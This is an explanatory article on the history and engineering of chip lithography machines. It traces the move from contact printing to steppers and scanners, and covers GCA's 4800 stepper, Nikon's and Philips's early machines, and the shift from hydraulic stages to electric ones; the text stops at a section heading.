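# From mechanical to electronic lithography machines: how chip-making equipment grew more complex, and how hard it would be to rebuild

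## What does a lithography machine do, and what makes one better than another?

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of an electronic circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Factories make nearly all chips this way, and the finest line the machine can print limits how small the parts of a chip can be. In the mid-1960s, many chip makers built their own machines for about $10,000 each, according to *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip* (Burbank, 1999). Today, a machine that prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water costs around 50 million euros, and one that prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light costs more than 300 million, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026).

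Buyers compare these machines on three properties, which correspond to the requirements for volume production that *Optical lithography* (Ronse, 2006) lists. Resolution is the finest detail the machine can print. Overlay is the error in placing one printed layer on top of another. Throughput is the number of wafers the machine exposes in an hour, and it largely determines the cost of each wafer.

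### One wafer, one layer

Printing starts with photoresist, a liquid plastic whose solubility changes under light. A coating machine drops a little onto the wafer, then spins the wafer fast. The excess flies off and most of the solvent evaporates, leaving a solid film typically 0.1 to 2 micrometres thick. (A micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre; a nanometre, nm, is a thousandth of a micrometre.) A short bake drives out the remaining solvent.

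The wafer then enters the lithography machine, which aligns it by locating the pattern already on the wafer and shifting the wafer until the new layer will land on the old ones. The machine brings the surface into focus and sends light through the mask, or reticle, a glass plate with the pattern for one layer in a chromium film. Light makes the exposed parts of a positive resist soluble and those of a negative resist insoluble. A developer washes the soluble parts away and leaves a stencil. Other equipment then etches the bare areas or fires ions into them. The textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* describes this sequence in more detail, including optional bakes and inspections.

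A chip is a stack of layers: transistors at the bottom, then insulation with holes for electrical contacts, then wiring. Each layer has a different shape, so each needs its own mask and its own pass through the machine. The earliest integrated circuits took about eight passes, by Burbank's count. SPIE's *Microlithography*, a 1990s interview with a lithography specialist, puts the number at 20 to 30. Small losses accumulate over that many passes. If every pass ruined 5 per cent of the chips, two-thirds would survive eight passes and only about a fifth would survive thirty.

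In exchange, the method prints many features at once. *Overview of Lithography* gives the example of a memory chip with 34 nm features, where a single exposure of about a tenth of a second prints more than 256 billion electrical contacts. Electron-beam machines instead draw the pattern point by point, and Hutcheson (2015) recalls in *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* that they managed 3 wafers an hour on a good day in the late 1970s.

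### From contact printing to the scanner

In contact printing, the oldest method, an operator clamped the mask directly against the resist. This gave good optical resolution, 0.5 µm according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Proximity Aligner and Projection Aligner* (2022). But dust caught between mask and wafer spoiled chips and scratched the mask, and the scratch then appeared on every later wafer. Chip makers threw masks away after six to ten uses. Ronse puts the practical range at 10 to 5 µm, so dirt and damage limited contact printing long before optics did.

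Proximity printing left a gap of 10 to 20 µm between mask and wafer. This improved yields, but light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern (diffraction), and over the gap this blurred the image to about 4 µm. A machine had to project the image from a distance to keep the mask safe and the image sharp.

Perkin-Elmer, a Connecticut maker of optical instruments, began working on projection lithography under a United States Air Force contract in 1967. Its first attempt used a lens with 16 elements. Glass bends each colour of light by a different amount, so the lens gave a sharp image only within a narrow band of ultraviolet and wasted most of the lamp's output. Abe Offner, a designer at the company, then turned to mirrors, which reflect all wavelengths alike. A pair of spherical mirrors distorts most of the picture, but Offner found an arrangement in which the distortions cancel within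 a ring about a millimetre wide. The machine could print the full pattern through this narrow ring by sweeping the mask and wafer past it, as a photocopier scans a sheet.

The sweeping was the hard part because Offner's layout required the mask and the wafer to move in opposite directions at exactly equal speeds. Doing this with two matched servomechanisms (motors under automatic position control) would have made the machine too expensive to sell. His colleagues Dave Markle and Jere Buckley eliminated one of them by using extra mirrors to fold the light path, so that mask and wafer could ride on a single carriage. They also turned the image so that a wobble of the carriage shifted mask and wafer by the same amount and did no harm. The carriage swung on a bearing of thin steel springs.

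Perkin-Elmer launched this machine, the Micralign, in 1973, and Texas Instruments bought the first one in 1974 for $98,000. Masks now lasted at least 100,000 exposures. Burbank reports that 60 per cent of 8088 chips, the processors used in the first IBM PC, were saleable, compared with 20 per cent with contact printing. The design succeeded because of its optics and mechanics, but Markle recalled regretting that he had put the electronics inside the desk, because they kept growing while the desk stayed the same size.

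The Micralign's mirrors accepted only a narrow cone of light. According to *Marching of the microlithography horses* (Lin, 2007), this limited its resolution to about 1.6 µm at a wavelength of 365 nm with the techniques of the time. The machine also needed a full-size mask of the entire wafer, which became harder to make as wafers grew and features shrank.

The stepper, on sale from 1978, exposes one small field of the wafer at a time instead of imaging the whole wafer. Its lens projects a reduced copy of the mask onto a field, then the stage (the moving table under the wafer) shifts the wafer so the lens can expose the next one. Because the field is small, the lens can collect a wider cone of light. Reduction shrinks the mask's errors along with its pattern, and the machine can align the wafer more closely. Steppers were slower than projection aligners, at 11 wafers an hour against 40, and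 more expensive, at $600,000 against $240,000, but the industry still moved to them. Hutcheson attributes this to steppers causing fewer defects, about one per square inch against four, which let them produce a good memory chip for roughly a fifth of the aligner's cost. His firm had made its name by forecasting that result, so he is not a neutral source.

Chips then outgrew the lens's field. A lens that stays sharp over a large field while collecting a wide cone of light needs a lot of glass, an amount Ronse describes as rising exponentially. The scanner, which Perkin-Elmer introduced in 1989, reduces the demand on the lens by lighting only a narrow slit and moving the mask and wafer through it together. The lens has to form a good image only within the slit, because the motion covers the other dimension. Scanning also averages out some lens errors and lets the machine refocus as it goes.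 But with a lens that reduces the pattern fourfold, the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer, usually in the opposite direction. Scanners therefore need two coordinated motions, which Markle and Buckley had deliberately avoided in their 1971 design.

### Resolution and depth of focus

Two formulas describe what any of the projection machines can print:

resolution = k1 × λ / NA

depth of focus = k2 × λ / NA²

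λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the cone of light that the optics gather. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the cone's edge and its axis at the wafer, and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the space above the wafer. Air has an index of about 1, which keeps NA below 1. Immersion machines fill that space with water, which has an index of 1.44 at 193 nm, so they can reach an NA of 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects sharpness, including the resist, the mask design and the angle of illumination.

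The handbook entry *Depth of Focus* derives the first formula from diffraction. A mask of evenly spaced lines splits light into one beam that goes straight on and others that leave to either side, at an angle given by sin θ = λ / p, where p is the distance from one line to the next. Finer lines send the side beams out at wider angles. One beam alone produces even brightness without lines, so the lens must collect at least two. When light falls straight onto the mask, the lens must collect the central beam and both of its neighbours, and the smallest p that allows this is λ / NA. Each line is half of p wide, so k1 is 0.5. If the light arrives at a slant, the lens can collect the central beam at one edge and a single neighbour at the other, and k1 can fall to 0.25. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of today's EUV machines, gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

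| Machine | Calculation of resolution | Resolution | Depth of focus if k2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stepper, mercury lamp | 0.8 × 436 nm / 0.28 | about 1.25 µm | about 5.6 µm |
| Immersion DUV scanner | 0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35 | about 39 nm | about 106 nm |
| EUV scanner | 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 | about 13 nm | about 124 nm |
| High-NA EUV scanner | 0.33 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 | about 8 nm | about 45 nm |

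From the early stepper to the immersion scanner, resolution improved 32 times. The larger aperture contributed a factor of 4.8, the lower k1 a factor of 3, and the shorter wavelength a factor of only 2.3. Ronse explains that the industry tries a new wavelength last because it usually requires new resists, light sources and lens materials, and easily takes five to ten years to mature. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than the immersion scanner's, but its mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens, so the net gain in resolution at NA 0.33 is about threefold.

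Depth of focus is the range of wafer heights over which the image stays acceptable. If the wafer sits a distance δ out of focus, the outer beams' path length differs from the central beam's by δ × (1 − cos θ). When the difference reaches a quarter of a wavelength, the beams no longer combine into a pattern. The factor k2, always below 1, is the fraction of that quarter wavelength a process can tolerate, so the last column of the table gives upper limits.

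The formula is an approximation for small apertures. It predicts that depth of focus shrinks by a factor of 2.78 when NA rises from 0.33 to 0.55, whereas the full expression gives 2.94, the figure Es'kin and colleagues report. Either way, a High-NA machine has to hold the wafer's surface within a few tens of nanometres of the right height, which is less than the thickness of most resist films.

### Why the three goals conflict

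Overlay matters because even a perfectly sharp wire is useless if it misses its contact. Ronse gives the traditional rule that overlay error may be up to about a third of the smallest feature. That allowed about 400 nm on the early stepper and would allow about 4 nm at 13 nm resolution. Current machines do considerably better than the rule requires. Intel finished acceptance tests of ASML's High-NA EXE:5200B in December 2025. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) gives the machine's overlay as 0.7 nm at 175 wafers an hour.

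Errors of this size come from many parts of the machine. *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2025) reproduces a simplified ASML overlay budget from 1999, which allowed 30 nm of error for a single machine. Its smaller entries include 12 nm for the stages and 1 nm for the stability of the interferometers, which measure position by counting and dividing wavelengths of laser light. An accompanying chart of disturbances includes sound, air pressure, vibration from cooling water, and the heat that the exposure light leaves in the lens, mask and wafer.

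Higher throughput makes most of these disturbances worse. ASML's fastest machines process 275 wafers an hour with almost 100 fields on each, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. That leaves 13 seconds per wafer and about 0.13 seconds per field, including the time to move between fields. The wafer tables accelerate at up to 7 g and the mask at up to 15 g. Harder acceleration shakes the frame and warms the motors. Brighter light shortens each exposure but heats the optics. Measuring the wafer at more points improves overlay but takes time, so ASML's machines carry two wafer tables and measure one wafer while exposing another.

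A larger aperture improves resolution but leaves less depth of focus, so the machine must level the wafer more exactly. High-NA optics also halve the exposure field, so the machine must expose roughly twice as many fields per wafer and accelerate its stages even harder to keep the same throughput. Relaxing any one of the three requirements would make the other two much easier to meet. For instance, a slow machine can let vibrations die away before it exposes.

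Throughput figures need care for the same reason. A scanner's rated throughput is higher if the resist needs less light. ASML rated its NXE:3400B at 125 wafers an hour for a dose of 20 millijoules of light per square centimetre, but it rates the EXE:5200B at a dose of 50 millijoules.

### Servo loops, analog and digital

The machine holds these tolerances with servo loops, in which a sensor measures where the stage is, a controller compares this with where the stage should be, and a motor moves the stage to reduce the difference. The scanner stage in Muller's example moves at 250 millimetres a second. Its loop runs 4,000 times a second and controls movement along three axes and rotation about each.

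Between two measurements that stage travels 62.5 µm, about five thousand times the 12 nm that the 1999 budget allowed for stage errors, so the controller cannot rely only on correcting errors after they appear. It also calculates in advance the force that the planned motion will need, a method known as feed-forward. The review *Ultra-precision engineering in lithographic exposure equipment for the semiconductor industry* stresses that this works only if the stage responds almost identically every time. Precise mechanics therefore remained necessary even as the electronics improved.

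A controller can be analog or digital. In an analog controller, a voltage represents the error, and amplifiers, resistors and capacitors turn it continuously into a current for the motor. To change its behaviour, engineers adjust or replace components. A digital controller reads the sensor at fixed intervals, converts the reading into a number, computes a response and converts that back into a current. Engineers can change its behaviour by editing software, and it can store a table of known stage errors or pass results between control loops. Gerard van Engelen, who led ASML's wafer-stage group, gave an example in Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme* (2011): when the wafer stage strays, the controller sends the error to the mask stage, which can correct for it.

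A digital controller has no information about what happens between readings, and a vibration too fast for the sampling rate shows up in the data as a slower one that does not exist. *Control of Wafer Scanners* (Butler, Heertjes and colleagues, 2020) lists these false signals among the field's main problems. It also describes a mathematical limit on both analog and digital control loops. A loop tuned to suppress vibration at some frequencies will amplify it at others.

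The stage bends as it accelerates, enough to matter at present accuracies, and the effect of the bending depends on where the stage is. *Active Compensation of Position Dependent Flexible Dynamics in High-Precision Mechatronics* (2024) describes a controller that estimates the bending from the position sensors and counteracts it, and reports a test on an EUV wafer stage. The control loop runs 20,000 times a second, so each cycle of measuring, estimating and correcting has to fit into 50 microseconds.

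## How did the first steppers work, and how much of them was electronic?

GCA, a Massachusetts company, began selling the first commercial wafer stepper in 1978 as the 4800 DSW, for "direct step on wafer". A laser measured the position of its stage and a computer ran its exposures. GCA had already used both in machines that made masks. The 4800 also had cast iron, gears and micrometer knobs, which make it look like workshop machinery next to a current scanner.

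### From aerial photographs to wafers

The mechanics go back to the 1930s and David Mann, a Harvard astronomer. He did not want the United States to depend on Zeiss, in Germany, for instruments that measured star plates and aerial photographs. In Mann's machines, the photograph lay on a stage under a microscope. The user turned a dial to rotate a lead screw (a ground cylinder with a very accurate thread), which moved the stage. The difference between two dial readings gave the distance the stage had moved, so the machine could be no more accurate than the screw's thread.

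Griff Resor, who later led GCA's stepper development, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Griff Resor* (2011) that craftsmen cut the screws on equipment the company had built for itself. New workers took so long to learn the craft that Resor's first assignment, in the 1960s, was to find an easier way to train them.

GCA's founders bought the Mann company in 1959, according to SEMI's *Oral History of James (Jim) E. Gallagher* (2012). Two years later Mann brought out the first commercial photo-repeater, the Model 971. A photo-repeater makes masks by projecting a chip pattern, drawn at ten times its final size, through a reducing lens onto a light-sensitive plate. It then moves the plate and repeats the exposure until copies of the pattern fill the plate. A stepper exposes a wafer in the same way. On the 971 an operator set each position by hand, and a 1967 model, the 1489,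 automated the movement, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Photo Repeater* (2022).

Computer control began with the pattern generator, a machine that produced the ten-times-size originals that mask shops had been cutting out of red plastic film with knives. GCA controlled it with a PDP-8, a small Digital Equipment Corporation computer that read the pattern from punched paper tape. Resor had never used a computer at university and learned to program on the PDP-8. With help from a Hewlett-Packard engineer, he then fitted the company's laser interferometers to a new mask-making machine.

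By 1976 GCA's photo-repeater, the 3696, had a Hewlett-Packard 5501A interferometer, a vibration-isolating table and a temperature-controlled chamber. Takahashi, a historian and former Canon engineer, concludes in *Investigation on Systemization of Technological Development of Photolithography Equipment* that GCA by then had the basic technologies a stepper needs. A mask maker who had used the 3696 supports this in a comment under the Chip History Center's *The Mann 3600 Photo Repeater by GCA Corporation*, saying it was similar to a 4800 without the alignment hardware.

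To turn its photo-repeater into a stepper, GCA mainly had to add alignment, because a stepper has to place each layer on top of earlier ones, while a photo-repeater prints on a blank plate. According to the Chip History Center's *GCA*, Bill Tobey, a GCA executive, proposed the conversion and Resor's team carried it out. *GCA* also dates the 4800 to the early 1970s and gives it about five times the resolution of projection aligners, but neither detail fits the other evidence. The Japanese histories agree on 1978, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)* puts the stepper's resolution close to that of the best projection aligners. The stepper produced fewer defects because its 10:1 lens shrank a 1 µm speck of dust on the mask to 0.1 µm, which is too small to print.

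GCA had trouble finding good enough lenses. The Mann company first bought microscope objectives in bulk from Bausch & Lomb, kept the best and returned the rest, but some batches contained none it could use. It then switched to Nikon, whose lenses were much better, but moving the focus by a few micrometres changed the size of the image beyond tolerance. This happened because light reached the outer parts of the image at a slant, so a change in height also moved the point where it landed. In a telecentric lens, the central ray of each beam meets the surface at a right angle, so a small height error doesn't shift the image. GCA switched from Nikon to Zeiss to get such a lens.

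The 4800 used Zeiss's S-Planar 10/0.28 of 1977, a 10:1 lens with an NA of 0.28. Zeiss's *History of lithography optics* gives its resolution as 1 µm. Resolving 1 µm at the stepper's wavelength of 436 nm requires a k1 of 0.64, which was optimistic for a factory in 1978.

### One exposure, step by step

The fullest operating instructions come from LPS, a laboratory at the University of Maryland. Its 4800 had a later lens than the machine GCA launched in 1978, so the operating procedure is a better guide to the original than the optical figures are. LPS's *GCA DSW 4800 Specifications* lists a wavelength of 365 nm and an NA of 0.315, but Zeiss made its first lens for 365 nm only in 1982. The sheet's resolution of 0.91 µm "in production" and depth of focus of 3.56 µm therefore do not describe the 1978 machine. Both figures were probably calculated rather than measured, since the standard formulas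 give exactly these values for an NA of 0.32, a k1 of 0.8 and a k2 of 1. LPS's users reached a resolution of 0.7 µm.

The operator first types a job file at a keyboard. LPS's *MANN GCA DSW 4800 Wafer Stepper* explains the entries: the distance between fields, the number of rows and columns, any fields to leave out, the focus setting in units of 0.25 µm, and an exposure time between 0.05 and 128 seconds. A tolerance setting from one to six determines how close the stage must be to its target, as measured by the laser, before the shutter will open.

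Next, the operator aligns the reticle by hand, without the computer. According to LPS's *MANN GCA DSW 4800 Wafer Stepper Alignment Procedure*, the operator swings the lamp housing aside, lays the reticle on its holder with the chromium side down, and swings a microscope over it. If the alignment marks are out of view, the operator pushes the reticle with both index fingers until they appear. The operator then lines up the right-hand mark with two micrometer knobs and the left-hand mark with a third, which rotates the reticle. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the other, so the operator alternates between them, then clamps the reticle with a vacuum, checks the marks again and swings the lamp back.

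To align the wafer, the operator types a command that resets the laser positioning system and places the wafer on its vacuum chuck. Two fixed microscopes, 63.5 mm apart, feed a television monitor. The operator moves the stage with one joystick until the right-hand mark on the wafer sits on its reference, then rotates the wafer with another joystick to align the left-hand mark. If no mark is visible, a key command makes the stage search outward in a rectangular spiral. Processing can stretch or shrink a wafer slightly. The operator can correct for this by lining up the left-hand mark again in one direction only, and the machine then adjusts the distance between fields.

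The operator lines up the marks by eye, through microscopes that view the wafer off to one side of the lens. The stage then has to carry the wafer a known distance to the lens, with the laser measuring its position. Any error in that distance becomes an overlay error on every chip.

After the operator presses the expose button, the machine runs the job file without further input. For each field, it moves into place, confirms the position, sets the focus and opens the shutter. A light sensor in the column measures the lamp's output, and the computer lengthens or shortens the exposure to deliver the dose in the file. The dose still depended on the calibration of the surrounding hardware. In 1997 a technician adjusted one component during the annual service, and LPS had to tell its users to roughly double the exposure times in their programs.

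Some 4800s needed less handwork. LPS notes that the control panel had buttons for automatic wafer handling and alignment, but its own machine lacked the hardware for them.

### The stage: gears underneath, springs on top

An engineer bought a GCA 6100C, built around 1985, for roughly its scrap value to make small optical and mechanical parts at home. According to the engineer's essay, *The yellow lights make it look more legitimate* (2021), GCA kept the same stage design, alignment system and mechanical construction from the 4800 through the AutoStep 200, so the 6100C is a reasonable guide to the earlier 4800. The sequel, *GCA 6100C Wafer Stepper Part 2* (2021), describes the stage piece by piece.

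Two sliding stages at the bottom, one on top of the other, move the wafer in the two horizontal directions. Each has an ordinary brushed electric motor, a gearbox, and a small gear that pushes a toothed brass rack. (Philips drove the stage of its early stepper hydraulically.) A tachometer on each motor measures its speed. This arrangement has to bring the wafer within a thousandth of an inch (25 µm) of its target, which is about twenty times the width of the lines the 4800 printed.

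A second stage on top removes the remaining error. It hangs on flexures, strips of spring steel that bend instead of sliding, so it has no play and almost no friction. It can travel only a few hundred micrometres, but that is enough to cover the 25 µm. Voice coils move the stage. Each is a coil of wire in a magnetic field, as in a loudspeaker, and pushes with a force proportional to the current through it.

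The controller uses measurements from a laser interferometer to set how far it pushes the stage. The laser produces light at two frequencies a few megahertz apart, and when the two overlap, the brightness pulses, or beats, at the difference between them. The instrument sends one of the two to a mirror on the stage. While the stage is still, the returning light beats at the same rate as a reference signal inside the instrument. When the stage moves, the reflection shifts the light's frequency, which changes the beat rate. Counting the cycles by which the two signals differ gives the distance travelled. A second mirror on the lens column lets the instrument measure the wafer's position relative to the lens, which is what matters for printing.

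According to the sequel, the stage positions to about 40 nm, and LPS's specifications list the same stepping precision, ±0.04 µm. Both appear to be design figures, and they describe only the stage. Its parts are surprisingly ordinary. Only the slides of the coarse stage seem to have needed special precision, and GCA ground even those by machine instead of having someone scrape them by hand. Electronics had also made part of the mechanical craft unnecessary. Mann's measuring instruments had relied for their accuracy on a thread that a craftsman needed years of practice to make, while the stepper relied on the wavelength of a laser that GCA could order from a catalogue. A successor to that laser was still on sale in 2021.

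The machine could also wait at each field for vibrations to die away. The 6100 processed about 35 six-inch wafers an hour, while a modern scanner processes 230 twelve-inch wafers, or about 26 times the wafer area. Controlling such a stage is manageable enough that a university control-engineering course used to assign this one as an exercise.

Other movements were cruder. A tiny motor and a worm gear rotated the wafer, with no sensor to check the result because the operator watched the marks anyway. The machine focused by raising or lowering the whole lens column. The column hung from two large plates of spring steel, and a stiff spring carried its weight. A light sensor measured the height of the wafer, and a voice coil moved the column. The column had almost no damping, so it kept vibrating after any disturbance.

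The engineer guessed from this that the 6100 focused only once per wafer. A reader who seems to have worked on the machines replied that they refocused at every field, and recalled watching the signal on an oscilloscope. The reader is probably right, because LPS's software kept the automatic focus away from the outermost 3 mm of the wafer, which would make little sense if the machine took only one reading in the middle. On later steppers the lens was too heavy to move, so GCA moved the wafer up and down instead.

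### What the tests found

GCA tested its machines by having them print vernier scales, a method described in *Testing The Mann Type 4800DSW Wafer Stepper* (Schneider, 1979). Suppose the machine prints a scale with a line every 10 µm, moves, and prints another beside it with a line every 10.1 µm. Only one pair of lines will coincide, and each 0.1 µm of error moves the match along by one line. An inspector with a microscope can therefore measure errors much smaller than the lines. Schneider used these patterns to measure the lens's distortion and reduction error, the rotation of each printed field, the repeatability of the stage, the registration between layers, and whether the stage's two directions of travel were at right angles. The paper compares recently built machines with GCA's specifications on each of these.

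Nine years later Comard (1988), in *GCA 4800 DSN wafer stepper*, measured much the same properties on a 4800 at the Rochester Institute of Technology. The machine printed lines and spaces of 1.4 µm across the whole wafer while tolerating a 10 per cent variation in exposure. This is coarser than Zeiss's 1 µm, but the test was harder because the lines had to survive ordinary process variation everywhere on the wafer.

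| Error | Specification | Comard's result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage precision | ±0.2 µm | Within |
| Registration between layers | ±0.35 µm | Within |
| Right angle between stage axes | ±0.5 arc seconds | Within, after correction |
| Lens distortion | ±0.2 µm | Within |
| Lens reduction | ±0.2 µm | Slightly outside |
| Rotation of each field | ±0.1 µm | Slightly outside |

Across a 76 mm wafer, half an arc second amounts to 0.18 µm, about half the registration allowance. The angle depends on two long mirrors on the stage, which GCA set square with thin metal shims. The laser measures only along the directions these mirrors define, so the electronics don't correct a mechanical error there. The two results outside specification also appear to come from mechanical settings. A field prints at an angle if the reticle sits at an angle, and the reduction depends on the spacing between reticle and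 lens.

The table also shows why the overlay error was larger than the stage's 40 nm. Air currents in the laser's path, temperature changes, lens distortion and the operator's judgement at the monitor all added error. In *Performance Characterization of a GCA 4800 Stepper*, Coniff (1990) ran test jobs on a 4800 two or three times a week, and all the results except registration agreed with the accepted values.

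### Nikon's route to the same machine

Nikon developed its stepper from its work on ruling engines, which make diffraction gratings by cutting about a thousand grooves per millimetre into glass with a diamond. The company's first engine, finished in 1964, was not accurate or stable enough for practical use. For the second, begun in 1967, its engineers adopted a control scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An optical sensor tracked the diamond, a laser interferometer tracked the glass, and the controller adjusted the speed of the glass to keep it in step with the diamond.

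Okuyama's history of semiconductors, *半導体の歴史* (2012), traces the drive system of Nikon's steppers to this scheme. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shoichiro Yoshida* (2012), Yoshida, who led the stepper project, said the ruling engine gave him his first practical experience with a laser interferometer. Nikon bought the engine's basic mechanical parts from an American toolmaker, Moore Special Tool, and developed its own control system for the glass stage. It then studied Moore's parts closely until it could make comparable ones.

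Around 1972 Yoshida and the lens designer Zenji Wakimoto showed their idea for a stepper to Burt Wheeler, the head of GCA's Mann division. According to Okuyama, Wheeler was not very interested, because a machine that had to position itself so precisely for every field seemed too slow for mass production. GCA announced a stepper four or five years later.

In 1976, a joint laboratory of Japan's government and chip makers ordered a stepper from Nikon. The laboratory had committed itself to electron beams, so the researchers who wanted a stepper got it approved as a device for checking masks. Nikon delivered the prototype in July 1978. Okuyama calls it the VL-SR2, while Nikon's *History* calls it the SR-1.

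Like the 4800, Nikon's stepper used 436 nm light and a 10:1 lens. It differed mainly in how it handled dust and heat. Nikon mounted the mask upright so that less dust would settle on it, and put the lamp in a separate housing to keep its heat away from the optics. Optical fibres carried the light from the lamp to the optics, and the designers shuffled the fibres within the bundle to even out the brightness.

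The commercial version, the NSR-1010G, went to Citizen Watch in January 1980. It resolved 1 µm over a field 10 mm square, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper (reduction-projection exposure system)*. That made it comparable to GCA's machine. For its 1981 successor, the NSR-1505G, Nikon chose a 5:1 lens with a field 15 mm square, accepting a slightly coarser resolution of 1.2 µm in exchange for almost three times the throughput. GCA brought out a 5:1 machine in 1983 and lost its market lead to Nikon soon afterwards.

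### Were they nearly mechanical?

The first steppers were partly electronic. The table lists the machine's tasks and what performed each one. It combines the manual version of the 4800 with the stage of the 6100.

| Task | What did the work | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the image | Mercury lamp, filter, lens | Optical |
| Aligning the reticle | Operator, microscope, micrometer knobs | Mechanical and optical |
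| Rough movement | Sliding stages, geared motors, tachometers | Mechanical, with analog speed measurement |
| Fine movement | Flexures, voice coils, laser interferometer | Mechanical guidance, electronic measurement and drive |
| Focusing | Springs, light sensor, voice coil | Mechanical and analog-electronic |
| Aligning the wafer | Operator, television picture, joysticks | Electronic, with a person judging the error |
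| Timing the exposure | Light sensor, computer, shutter | Computed |
| Choosing and ordering the fields | Job file | Computed |

Considering how the 4800 would work without its electronics shows their importance better than counting rows does. Without the interferometer, the gears would leave the wafer up to 25 µm from its target, and the second layer of a chip would miss the first completely. Without the computer, someone would have to set the position and exposure of every field on every wafer. Operators did work that way on the Model 971 in 1961, so "nearly mechanical" describes that machine well, but it does not describe the 4800 of 1978.

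The description is still partly right. The electronics were modest even for their time. The engineer who bought the 6100C called them terrible and found the software, which ran on a PDP computer, unfriendly. On a manual machine, the electronics could move the wafer to a given position very accurately, but a person had to look at the marks to tell whether it was the right position. The surviving machines probably strengthen the impression, since most of the GCA steppers still in university laboratories now run under manual control.

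## Why did electric motors and digital control replace hydraulics and hand adjustment?

Linear electric motors replaced hydraulics because they could accelerate much faster and because oil leaks were a serious risk in a chip factory. Hydraulic stages were already precise enough. Philips had a working stepper with one, the Silicon Repeater, by the end of 1973, more than four years before GCA sold its first stepper. It placed wafers to within 0.1 µm, while GCA later specified ±0.2 µm for the 4800. Hand adjustment lasted longer than hydraulics, but became impractical as the number of settings grew from a handful to dozens.

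| Machine | What moves the stage | What carries it | What measures its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Repeater 2 and PAS 2000 (to 1982) | Three hydraulic motors in an H | Film of oil | Laser interferometers |
| PAS 2500 (1986) and PAS 5500 (1991) | Three linear motors in an H | Film of air | Laser interferometers |
| First Twinscan scanners (2000) | Linear motors, with voice coils for fine movement | Film of air | Laser interferometers |
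| Twinscan NXT scanners (2008) | Planar motor, with voice coils for fine movement | Magnetic field | Grid encoders |

### Oil at 80 bar

In *ASML's Architects*, Raaijmakers (2019) reconstructs Philips's work from more than 300 hours of interviews, so many details rest on memories three or four decades old. Herman van Heek, an engineer at Philips's research laboratory, Natlab, built the first Silicon Repeater on the base of an existing machine for drawing masks. Hydraulic motors pushed two carriages that floated on films of pressurised oil above a granite block.

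Oil suits this job because it hardly compresses, so a piston stays in place once the valves close. A film of oil also has no sticking friction, which makes a dry slide jerk as it starts to move. At 80 bar, the oil exerts 800 newtons on each square centimetre of the piston.

Reusing the old base saved months but slowed the machine. One carriage moved the wafer, and the other carried the lens and lamp, a heavy load that shook the machine after every step. Each step and each exposure took half a second, and a whole wafer took three minutes.

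Compressed air did much of the remaining work, including gripping wafers and levelling the stage. Van Heek's colleagues told him to use electronics instead. He stayed with air partly because Natlab's electronics designers had little interest in building a machine controller, while his mechanical designer, Ad Bouwer, could work quickly with standard air valves. Elcoma, the Philips division that made chips, eventually supplied the control electronics in a rack six feet high.

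The laser interferometer made the machine sensitive to air pressure. When the pressure falls by one hectopascal, the laser's wavelength grows by about 0.27 parts per million, which causes an error of 27 nm over 100 mm of travel. A fall of four hectopascals would cause an error as large as the machine's whole tolerance. Van Heek asked the Dutch weather service how fast pressure could change and concluded that he had to measure it at least once an hour. According to Raaijmakers, GCA's engineers overlooked this effect in the 4800.

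In the mid-1970s Steef Wittekoek led the design of a second version. He fixed the lens to the granite, so only the wafer had to move. Bouwer arranged three hydraulic motors in the shape of an H, which could move the wafer in both directions and also rotate it slightly. The new machine also had a sealed oil circuit, whereas the first let oil run over the base into a tray.

At 80 bar, even a tiny leak fills a room with oil mist, so sealing did not solve the problem. Philips engineers had seen this several times, and the contamination had stopped chip production for months. At Natlab, oil once sprayed from the Silicon Repeater's pipes and coated the room within seconds.

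Ronald Beelaard, who ran stepper development at Philips's Science & Industry division, decided to eliminate the hydraulic oil. On the small team he assigned to the job, Frans Klaassen, a recent graduate, designed the electric stage almost alone. Klaassen used long lead screws for coarse movement and a piezoelectric actuator, a crystal that stretches under voltage, for the last 10 µm. The screws were accurate to a few micrometres, but they left the stage vibrating after each move, and the fine actuator could not start until the vibration died away. The mechanism also measured six feet on a side. GCA had successfully combined coarse and fine movement using geared motors and a spring-mounted upper stage, so the failure of Klaassen's design does not show that mechanical drives were unworkable.

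### The PAS 2000 and its electronics

Near the end of 1979 Wim Troost, the director responsible, ordered the team to stop redesigning and copy Natlab's second machine exactly, including its oil hydraulics. A year later the copy, the PAS 2000, still did not work. Natlab's workshop had made small changes without recording them on the drawings, and the division's engineers had added improvements of their own despite the order. Their hydraulic stage had the same dimensions as the original but was much slower. Vibration from the pump also travelled through the oil to the stage and blurred the image.

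The electronics caused much of the delay. The team had hard-wired almost all of the control system, so every change required soldering. Programmable parts were already on the market, but the team's leader, Richard George, knew little about them. The division's electrical workshop also altered his team's circuit drawings without asking, and at least one finished board did not work.

In March 1982, with a delivery to IBM due in June, Natlab sent its stepper researchers to help. The combined team worked sixteen hours a day in two shifts for three months, mostly on the electronics and software. The machine was shipped to IBM's factory in Burlington, Vermont, on 1 July, about three weeks late.

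IBM sent its evaluation in November. The lens printed 1 µm lines across a field 7 mm square, but IBM could not get the required resolution in three corners of the full 10 mm field. IBM praised the alignment system, which viewed the wafer's marks through the projection lens. This avoided the error that came from the fixed distance between the microscopes and the lens on GCA's machine. IBM called the software excellent but far too complicated, because operators had to type cryptic commands.

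IBM also found oil leaks and listed the hydraulics as a weakness, but it only asked Philips to seal every connection completely. Perkin-Elmer, which was looking for a partner in steppers, was more concerned about the oil and liked the electrically driven stage of a small competitor, Censor. It still preferred Philips overall and went to Censor only after Philips failed to decide within a week. Neither company ruled Philips out because of the hydraulics, although IBM never placed an order.

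### How a linear motor moves a wafer

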